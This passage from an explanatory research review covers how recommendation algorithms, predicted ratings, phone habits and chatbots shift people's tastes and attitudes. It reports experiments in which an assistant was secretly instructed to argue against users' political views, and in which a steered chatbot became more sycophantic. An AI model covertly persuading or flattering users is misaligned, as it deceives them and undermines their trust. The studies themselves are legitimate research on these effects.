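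The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that volunteers would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The shares were 27.3% and 21.5% for posts from political activists, and 11.3% and 26.7% for posts from news organisations. Some people began to follow activists they saw in the algorithmic feed. Because the chronological feed shows every account a person follows, those activists still appear after the algorithm is switched off.

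The extension data support this account. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds had a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had never switched. However, only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study.

A bigger weakness is that no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had stayed with the default, and the first group may be easier to influence. They reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held, but they could not do the same for personality. The data also do not prove that following activists changed people's opinions, since people could have followed activists because their opinions had changed.

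If the account is right, the same thing could happen on a music service. Suppose the listener follows three AI "artists" in the spring because the mix introduced her to them. If the service stops recommending AI songs in December, she may still get new releases from those three, and the service will log them as music she asked for.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Earlier and larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, around the 2020 US election. Meta could not block the results, but the project's independent observer thought the company had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

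Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In a related experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their attitudes also stayed the same.

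In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm on but, for three months, had it rank posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared a person's political leaning. These sources supplied 36% of what participants with the altered feed saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and the sample of 23,377 participants was large enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Participants with the altered feed also clicked on, liked or shared the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate than the control group did.

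### Whether the Meta experiments missed the effect

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the experiment with chronological feeds found no effect because it only switched an algorithm off. By 2020 its participants had presumably spent years following accounts the algorithm had shown them, and they kept seeing those accounts. The X experiment supports this explanation, because switching the algorithm off had no effect there either. Experiments that also removed the followed accounts support it too. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook temporarily in 2018, political polarization fell. A similar trial in 2020 appeared to lower support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

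The explanation fits the experiment on like-minded sources less well. Nyhan and colleagues demoted those sources even when people followed them, so old subscriptions could not fully restore the exposure. If years of earlier use explain this null result too, their effect must have lasted in people's opinions and not only in the accounts they followed. That is possible, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture it, but they found no sign that the results differed between new and long-standing Facebook users. They also warn that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. For ethical reasons, they did not test adding it.

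The choice of outcome may matter as much as whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Much of the Meta research concerned polarization, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on. Nyhan and colleagues also asked about issues and candidates, but scored the answers by how closely they matched the person's own side. If a feed moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would score higher and liberals lower, and the average might barely change.

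Another experiment on X found an effect among people who already used the algorithmic feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in that feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. They targeted these posts directly, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other.

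All these experiments could also miss effects that reach everyone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta experiment with chronological feeds could not detect this. If streaming services reward a certain sound and musicians adopt it, listeners who never use recommendations will also hear it.

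The one-way explanation is therefore plausible but unproven for the chronological feeds. A direct test would recruit new users of a platform, give only some of them the algorithmic feed, and later switch it off for half of that group.

### Predicted ratings that pull people's own ratings

Many services display a predicted rating beside each item, such as "4.5 stars for you". In three laboratory experiments, the information-systems researcher Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether these predictions change how people rate what they have just seen (*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, 2013). In the first two, people saw what they believed was a system's prediction, watched a television programme and rated it straight afterwards. The researchers had set some predictions artificially high or low, and people's ratings moved towards them.

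The third experiment used jokes and found that the prediction's influence grew in proportion to its error. The prediction also influenced people less when they thought the system was unreliable, which suggests they treated it as information and were not just repeating a number they had in mind.

When a person gives a programme four stars after seeing a high predicted rating, the prediction may have made them enjoy it more, or it may only have influenced their rating because they were unsure how many stars to give. The ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. There is some evidence that the influence extends beyond ratings, since *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) reports that recommendations also affect people's economic behaviour.

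Either way, the bias contaminates the system's training data. Suppose the listener would give a song three stars if left alone, but the service predicts five and her rating moves a quarter of the way towards the prediction, to 3.5. The service's measured error is then 1.5 stars instead of 2, and the rating it stores is half a star too high. If it retrains on ratings like this one, it will keep overestimating how much she likes such songs, and it will look more accurate than it is.

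### Habit formation in phone use

Repeated use can also build a habit, and a habit can raise usage whether or not people enjoy the apps more. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this by temporarily paying people to use their phones less. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

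While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The difference was 19 minutes in the first three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the next three. About a fifth of the reduction therefore remained three to six weeks after the payments ended.

Allcott and colleagues model habit as a stock, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

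next s = ρ × (s + x)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the habit fades more slowly. The benefit a person gets from the apps includes the terms ζ × x × s and φ × s. If ζ is positive, past use makes each extra minute more attractive. But φ can be negative, in which case a stronger habit also leaves the person worse off however much they use the apps today. How much less people used the apps after the payments ended is evidence about ζ and ρ. It does not show whether people like the apps more, so the model allows for the same split between wanting and liking found in research on addiction.

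People predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn, yet they hardly did so. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who fully takes habits into account. People can apparently know that an app is habit-forming without considering this when they decide how much to use it.

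A second part of the trial suggests that people use these apps more than they want to. Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on their own apps, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Using a model that combines both parts of the trial, they estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on data from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos became so common.

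Habit formation could reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*. For example, someone who has spent months finding good channels on YouTube gets more out of the next hour there.

### Attitudes, ratings and habits are not tastes

In all of these experiments, something else changed along with exposure, and the researchers mostly measured something other than taste, so none is a pure test of mere exposure.

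| Experiment | What it measured | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| X feeds | Political attitudes and accounts followed | Arguments, news and signs of what other people think |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds | Political attitudes and use | The same, along with less time on the platform in the chronological trial |
| False predicted ratings | Ratings after a single viewing | A hint about how good the programme is |
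| Payments to use phones less | Minutes of use, as a sign of habit | Money, and new ways of spending the free time |

The X experiment comes closest to everyday exposure, but activists' posts are meant to persuade, like chatbots' messages in persuasion trials. Someone who becomes less sympathetic to Zelensky after seven weeks may have read new arguments or new claims, true or false, and we can't tell how much of the change came from repetition. Following a new account isn't clear evidence of a new taste either, because the person may have liked that kind of account all along and only now discovered it.

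Music would allow a cleaner test, because most songs do not argue for anything. A service could randomly vary how many songs in an unfamiliar style it played to each listener, without showing predicted ratings or letting listeners follow the artists. After a break of a few weeks, all the listeners would rate new songs in that style without knowing who or what had made them. If those who had heard more of the style liked the new songs better, repeated exposure would be the most likely reason, although they might also have learned to notice more in the music.

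## Experiments with chatbots and AI-generated content

Unlike a music service, which mostly chooses among existing songs, a chatbot writes every reply itself, so researchers can change its manner for some users and keep everything else the same. Several teams have run such trials for weeks at a time, and these are the best evidence on how people's liking for an AI system changes with use. Experiments with AI-made pictures and music usually last a single session.

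### Four weeks with warm and cold chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 2,028 UK adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions of the same language model, Llama 3.1. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

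To set the warmth, the researchers changed the model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies to train a "steering vector", a further list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v

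Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The five versions used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it colder. Steering is more complicated than giving a chatbot written instructions, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked the chatbots to change their manner, those with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

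The vector changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but people may still have been reacting partly to flattery.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and helpfulness ratings did not change in the same way.

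The fall in ratings of the warm versions looks like habituation, and the rise in ratings of the cold versions looks like mere exposure, but random assignment supports a causal claim only about the narrowing gap between them. Everyone's ratings could have drifted for another reason, such as boredom with the study. If boredom lowered all the ratings, people grew to like the cold versions more than their ratings show and tired of the warm ones less.

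People liked the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) most, and they liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that they had become warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as a model at λ = 0.28.

### Wanting the chatbot more

Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose over the month in every group, somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a steady growth in wanting.

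The trial's clearest sign of an induced preference shift is in how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had used a warm version rated this 5.8 points higher out of 100 than those who had used a cold one. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the rating by 7.5 points. Both comparisons were randomised and adjusted for people's answers before the trial. The question was about AI companionship in general, so the effect went beyond a single chatbot.

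Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress had risen or fallen over the month.

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit the split that incentive-sensitisation theory describes. However, this figure includes everyone in the month-long trial, even those with cold versions, so it does not measure the effect of warmth. Warm versions led to one more such case for every 23 users than cold versions did, a difference of about four percentage points. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, there was one more case for every 11 than among those who discussed policy with a cold version. The classification also ignored the size of each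 change, so someone whose liking barely fell counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot.

To see what repeated use added, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people from the same pool, who talked to the chatbot in one session and answered questions again about a month later. In this group, a warm version of the chatbot had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship. People who had used the chatbot for a month wanted AI companionship more than those who had used it once. They also had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so these differences are weaker evidence than the differences between warm and cold versions.

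People felt better just after talking to a warm version, though this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, and the estimates were precise enough to make an effect above 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. People who had discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy conversations helped people and the personal ones had no effect, but that comparison was not randomised either.

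People who say they want AI company may also not use it much. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had kept using the chatbot, while 40 in the other group had kept playing word games. Word games are a demanding comparison because many people find them habit-forming, but the result doesn't suggest that three weeks of chatting forms a habit in most people.

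### How perceptions of a new chatbot change

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. Once a week for four weeks, they talked to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and answered the same questions about it that they had earlier answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points higher, on average, they rated their own companion than the chatbot on some of the 22 measures.

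| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Connection | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The gap widened in the second week and began to narrow in the third. Hwang and colleagues call this convergence and project that the gap would close after five to eight sessions on most of the converging measures. However, the gaps in week 4 were mostly close to those in week 1, so people's views of the new chatbot dipped and recovered more than they improved. People probably viewed the new chatbot favorably at first because of expectations they brought with them, since those who thought highly of their own companion also thought highly of the new chatbot.

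Even the recovery is weak evidence that familiarity improved people's views. Only 84 of the 110 people were still taking part in week 4, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. From the second week the chatbot could also draw on earlier conversations, which may have made it more enjoyable to talk to. The study had no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

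*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more useful over repeated sessions and became more willing to take its advice. Both changes were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Personalising the chatbot did not make its usefulness ratings rise faster. People may have learned what to ask it, which would be a gain in skill rather than a change in taste.

### Changing standards for other people

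People's preference for an AI system can grow because they come to like the system more or the alternatives less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both. The study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to use no chatbot or to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day for three weeks.

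All the participants could still turn to friends and family for advice, but those who used the sycophantic chatbot preferred friends and family over the AI less strongly than those who used the neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. It appeared early and then held steady, so a few conversations may have been enough to produce it.

People in the sycophantic-chatbot group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

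Participants felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, but in the trial with warm and cold versions this feeling declined. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about it after every conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined the answers with those to questions about connection. It isn't clear whether this difference explains the opposite results.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports a similar change of standard with pictures. People who had seen job candidates' profiles with AI-generated faces later rated real candidates lower than people who had seen real faces first did. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. If the same happened with music, months of polished AI songs could make human recordings sound rough to a listener, even if she never came to like the AI songs.

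In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI in one conversation became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next. They chose immediately afterwards, so these two experiments alone can't show whether the preference lasts.

People may not keep enjoying the chatbot they choose after a short trial. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appealed most in the first session, before its advantage wore off.

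### Covert and open persuasion

A company could also use a chatbot to change people's views deliberately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with an assistant they built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

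| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation's advantage may shrink over time, because people gave their views immediately after the conversation. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which argued in favour of social media with some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations initially and by 0.10 three weeks later.

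After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert argument, so the researchers gave everyone economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. By contrast, X's algorithm could show political posts every time someone opened the feed.

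Lack of contact does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who encountered the argument because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. More repetition did not seem to increase the effect. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings there would be for the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings met the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

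The trial's data are consistent with this kind of covert persuasion having an effect of up to about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fairly tight limit. A more determined company might achieve more by training a model to persuade or by slanting its answers on many subjects, but it would also risk discovery. Even with the restrained instructions, people were more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it.

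The limit does not apply to changes in taste. An assistant can make an argument about basic income only in a suitable conversation, but its tone and vocabulary are present in every reply, and people can get used to them without accepting any claim. In the experiment with "mug" and "cup", people adopted a chatbot's words almost without noticing.

The trial could not have detected such a change anyway, because all three groups used much the same assistant for 12 weeks. If they had come to like its style, the change would have cancelled out when Velez and colleagues compared the groups. In the four weeks before the experiment, participants' average rating of their experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5. This could be mere exposure, but people may also have become better at using the assistant, and there was no comparison group without it.

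### Stated dislike and actual ratings of AI-made work

People's opinions of AI-made music can be much worse than their ratings of the songs. *Liking Without Endorsing* (Edelblum and Poe, 2026) found that people expected to enjoy AI-generated music less than human music, but the difference shrank once they listened. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract, but within 60 seconds of listening, they rated an AI-generated song as highly as one labelled human-made.

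This is too fast to be an acquired taste. A more likely reason is that people expected the song to be worse than it was. If the hypothetical listener reacts the same way, some of the rise in her ratings could come from correcting her low expectations early on, and her taste may not have changed.

Even when participants enjoyed the AI songs, they were less willing to play them again or share them. The university puts the drop in their willingness to endorse the songs at 15 to 25%. A service that measured preference by completed plays would miss this reluctance. The warm-chatbot trial showed the reverse pattern, with some people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

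The dislike was more persistent outside music. Edelblum and Poe found that people continued to rate writing lower when they believed an AI had produced it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, found the same with pictures. They showed each of 316 Americans one of three AI-generated pictures and told about half that a human artist had made it. Average appreciation was 4.93 out of 7 with the human label and 4.32 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

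People who saw one picture were not significantly more willing to accept AI as an artist than another 154 people who saw none. Among those whose picture was labelled as AI-made, people who admired it accepted AI as an artist more readily, but they may already have been more open to AI art.

How much people like a work is linked to whether they think AI made it, even when the work has no label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes several studies in which people guessed whether a picture, poem or piece of music was AI-made, and they preferred the works they thought were made by humans. In one study, 65 people judged 60 images, and it made no difference whether they guessed the origin first or rated the image first.

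The label experiment shows that beliefs about origin can change liking. Liking could also change beliefs about origin, if people assume that anything they like must be human-made. The listener might then come to enjoy an unlabelled AI song and, because she enjoys it, be even surer that a person made it. She could go on believing that she dislikes AI music while her ratings rise.

The way researchers measure preference can also affect the results. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, 2025), 250 people rated pictures on a scale and another 102 chose between pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results, and only the choices showed a reliable preference for human art. Similar ratings for AI and human songs may therefore hide a preference that would appear if listeners had to choose between them.

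### Repeated exposure to AI-made images

Few experiments have shown people AI-made work repeatedly and then measured how much they like it. Smith (2025) describes two in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a Duke University doctoral dissertation. Smith made 42 surrealist landscapes with the image generator DALL·E 2. Participants saw a random half of them three times each, for three seconds at a time, without learning that an AI had made them. After Smith told them that some of the images were AI-generated, they rated all 42 for how much they liked them and how likely it was that a human had made them.

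The 88 participants in the first experiment liked the repeated pictures no more than the new ones but were slightly more likely to think a human had made the repeated ones. The second experiment, with 303 participants, found no sign of either effect. Liking averaged 3.13 out of 5 for repeated pictures and 3.11 for new ones, and the scores for human origin were 2.93 and 2.90.

Smith had trouble producing the mere exposure effect with anything, so these results do not show that AI art is exempt from it. People liked abstract paintings they had seen three times no better than new ones, and found the familiar ones less moving. Smith also showed 36 students Chinese characters, a standard stimulus in this research, five times each. The students rated them only slightly more beautiful than new ones, and the difference was not significant. Three brief showings in one session may be too few to produce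 the effect.

Repetition can still change what people believe about an image. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge how credible repeated and new images were. People found repeated images more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated. This does not contradict Smith's second experiment, because judging whether an image is credible is different from judging whether a human painted it. Neither judgement is the same as liking, so repetition could make AI images more believable without making them more attractive.

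No trial seems to have repeatedly exposed people to AI-made pictures, music or writing over days or weeks and measured whether they came to like the style. Among studies of pictures, Smith's experiments come closest, but they lasted one session and tested liking for images people had already seen. The chatbot trial lasted a month, and ratings of the cold versions rose, which hints that people can come to like AI-written text they first found dull. But participants rated only the chatbot they were using. To test whether they had acquired a taste for its style, researchers would have to give them an unfamiliar chatbot that wrote the same way, and compare their ratings with those of people who had spent the month with a different style.

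## Estimating how fast preferences could shift

Nobody seems to have run a long trial of AI-made music or pictures, so any estimate of speed has to be calculated from how far one exposure shifts a preference and how many exposures a person gets in a day. Researchers have measured the effect of one exposure only roughly, mostly for things like nonsense words and vegetables. Daily exposure is easy to overestimate because many published figures count what people produce with AI rather than what anyone hears or reads.

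### The exposure equations

Curmei and colleagues represent a person's taste, π, and each piece of content, v, as lists of numbers of the same length. To get her rating, they multiply the matching numbers, add up the results and add some random noise, ε:

rating = π₁v₁ + π₂v₂ + … + ε

Under mere exposure, her taste changes after each item:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ × (v(t) − π(t))

Here π(t) is her taste at time t, v(t) is the item the system shows her at that time, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between her taste and the item that one exposure closes.

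Suppose the first number stands for acoustic sound and the second for studio polish, though the numbers in real systems rarely have such clear meanings. A listener with a taste of (0.8, 0.1) hears an AI song at (0.2, 0.9) and, ignoring noise, rates it 0.25. If γ is 0.1, her taste moves to (0.74, 0.18), and she would now rate the same song 0.31. Her rating of a folk song at (0.9, 0.1) drops from 0.73 to 0.68, although she has heard no folk music in between.

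The equation for hedonic adaptation has the same form, but the pull is towards a fixed baseline taste, b, whatever the system shows:

π(t+1) = π(t) + h × (b − π(t))

At each step, she recovers a fraction h of the distance back to the baseline. Curmei and colleagues, who use γ for both fractions, combine the two effects by adding the two changes.

They warn that they have not fitted these equations to any real recommendation system and do not claim that they would fit one well. They also list several simplifications. The model treats being shown an item as the same as consuming it, so a song skipped after three seconds counts in full. It assumes that people already have preferences about content they have never seen. It also moves a person's taste towards an item no matter how much she dislikes it, which does not match the laboratory results on unpleasant pictures and smells.

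The experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite provide no value for h in the adaptation equation, because none of them shows a changed taste returning to where it started. They show enjoyment of songs and pictures falling within about a minute of exposure, and enjoyment of a sticker falling over three days.

### How Ex2Vec fits the rise and fall of interest

The exposure equation has no place for boredom. Ex2Vec, which Sguerra and colleagues built from Deezer's listening records, includes both boredom and forgetting. It gives every listener and every song a position, and treats the distance between them as a measure of how unfamiliar the song is to her. Each play shortens that distance for a while:

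d(t) = d₀ − λ × [sum over past plays of (t − tⱼ + c)^(−0.5)]

The starting distance is d₀, and tⱼ is the time of the j-th play. The step size λ sets how much plays matter and differs between listeners. The constant c limits how much a very recent play can count. The distance cannot fall below zero. The exponent of −0.5 comes from research on human memory and makes a play's effect fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. With c at 3, the value Sguerra and colleagues started from, a play counts for 0.58 when it happens, 0.33 after six units of time and 0.10 after 97.

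A second equation turns distance into interest:

interest = α × d + β × d² + constants

If α is positive and β is negative, this is an inverted U with its peak at d = −α/(2β). Interest in a song that starts beyond the peak rises as plays bring the song closer, then falls once it passes the peak. Interest in a song that starts nearer than the peak falls from the first play, which fits the steady decline that Sguerra and colleagues had found for classic rock.

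The researchers fitted the model by adjusting the positions and constants until its output matched, as closely as possible, which songs people had played for more than 80% of their length. They used about 1.5 million plays of 878 songs by 3,600 listeners, then tested the model on pairs of listeners and songs that they had held back. It predicted whether someone would hear a song out with 64% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for assuming that the listener would do whatever they did last time. The curve therefore has some predictive value, but it leaves most of the variation in listening unexplained.

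Ex2Vec can't show how fast a taste for a style develops, because a play changes interest only in the song played. The change also doesn't last, since the distance drifts back to d₀ if the listener stops playing the song. In the mere exposure equation, by contrast, someone who stops listening keeps the taste that her last song left her with. The feeding trials suggest that both can occur, since children still ate a vegetable months after they had learned to like it, while a taste for less salt probably fades when people return to salty food.

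### A worked example

If the listener's starting taste is 0, a typical AI song is 1, and γ is 0.01, each AI song closes 1% of the remaining gap. After n songs the gap is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 69. If she hears 50 AI songs a day and nothing else, her taste moves halfway to the typical AI song in less than two days and 97% of the way in a week.

Now add a pull of 0.03 per song back towards her starting taste. Her taste, x, stops moving when the two pulls balance:

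0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.03 × x

This gives x = 0.25, so she settles a quarter of the way across. She also gets there sooner, covering half the distance to that point in 17 songs.

Human-made songs lower the end point further. Suppose that a share p of her songs are AI-made and that the rest match her starting taste. On average, she then settles at

x = p × γ / (γ + h)

| AI songs in the mix | End point without a pull back | End point with a pull of 0.03 |
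|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of the way | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.125% |

The mix brings the end point closer to where she began but does not change how many songs it takes her to get halfway to that point. The result also depends on which human songs she hears. If the service picked the ones that sound most like its AI songs, she would end up further from where she began than the table shows.

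These end points are sensitive to the model's assumptions. In their simulations, Curmei and colleagues used 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for adaptation. With those values, a listener who heard only AI songs would end up 91% of the way across instead of 25%. The end points also depend on whether the pull back works per song or per day. People presumably forget as time passes, not as they play more songs. With the earlier values, if the pull of 0.03 came once a day, after 50 AI songs, the listener would settle about 93% of the way across.

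### Why two days is not credible

A γ of 0.01 is plausible for a single item. In Zajonc's first experiment, ratings of nonsense words rose about 30% of the way from their starting point to the top of the scale over 25 showings, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.014. The problem is applying such a figure to a whole style of music and then multiplying it by 50 songs a day.

The equation gives the fiftieth song of the day as much weight as the first. But people who heard their favourite song nine times in a row enjoyed it less each time, and ratings in the laboratory rose more slowly as the number of showings grew. Salt is a useful comparison because people taste it several times a day. Ponzo and colleagues give 4 to 12 weeks for the shift in preference, or about 80 to 250 meals. That number of meals is not far from what a γ of 0.01 would predict, but the shift takes far more days than in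 the example. The trials also involved large changes to people's diets. Liem and Russell describe the sodium cuts in two of them, 21% and 24%, as rather severe, and think it unclear whether smaller cuts would change the preference at all.

For sweetness, the equation seems to fail altogether. In the trial reviewed by Čad and colleagues, eating a sweeter or less sweet diet for six months made no detectable difference to liking. Another review, *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, reports that in studies lasting less than a month, people who ate a lot of sweet food came to prefer sweetness less than the comparison groups did. In one of these studies, people who ate mostly sweet food for 24 hours tended to want savoury snacks the next day. This looks like satiation, which works in the opposite direction to mere exposure.

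*The sweet tooth of infancy* cites a study in which five-year-olds liked a sweetened drink more after having it for eight days. But the paper's own data showed no link between how much sweet food babies ate in their first year and how much they liked sweetness. Eight days may be enough to change how much someone likes one drink, even though a year is not enough to change a general taste for sweetness. A liking for AI music as a whole is closer to a general taste.

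The chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a rough estimate of γ for a style. Engagement ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. If we assume those users were 50 points short of fully liking the style, each session closed about 0.4% of the gap. Closing half the gap would then take about 180 sessions, or more than eight months of weekday conversations. Each session contained several replies, so the effect of a single reply would be even smaller. However, ratings of the warm versions fell, which the mere exposure equation cannot produce when every reply has the same style.

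Covert persuasion looks slow for a different reason, which is that exposures on a chosen subject can be hard to deliver. Velez and colleagues moved opinions by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale in eight weeks, but people assigned to the covert assistant had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if it argued in favour, and 1.8 if it argued against. Suppose that the typical person's view was two points away from the one the assistant argued for. With a γ of 0.01, two or three exposures would then shift that view by about 0.05 points, as the trial found. The match is partly luck, since the two-point gap is a guess and an argument is more than an exposure. Still, the trial does not show that each exposure did less than the example assumes. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the news stories and suggested topics they added to create openings for the subject,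 reaching the same share of people would have taken another 11 weeks.

The weakest part of the two-day estimate may be the assumption that a person gets 50 relevant exposures a day, all pushing the same way and each having its full effect. Whether anyone's exposure is like this depends on what they hear, watch and read.

### How much AI-made content people meet

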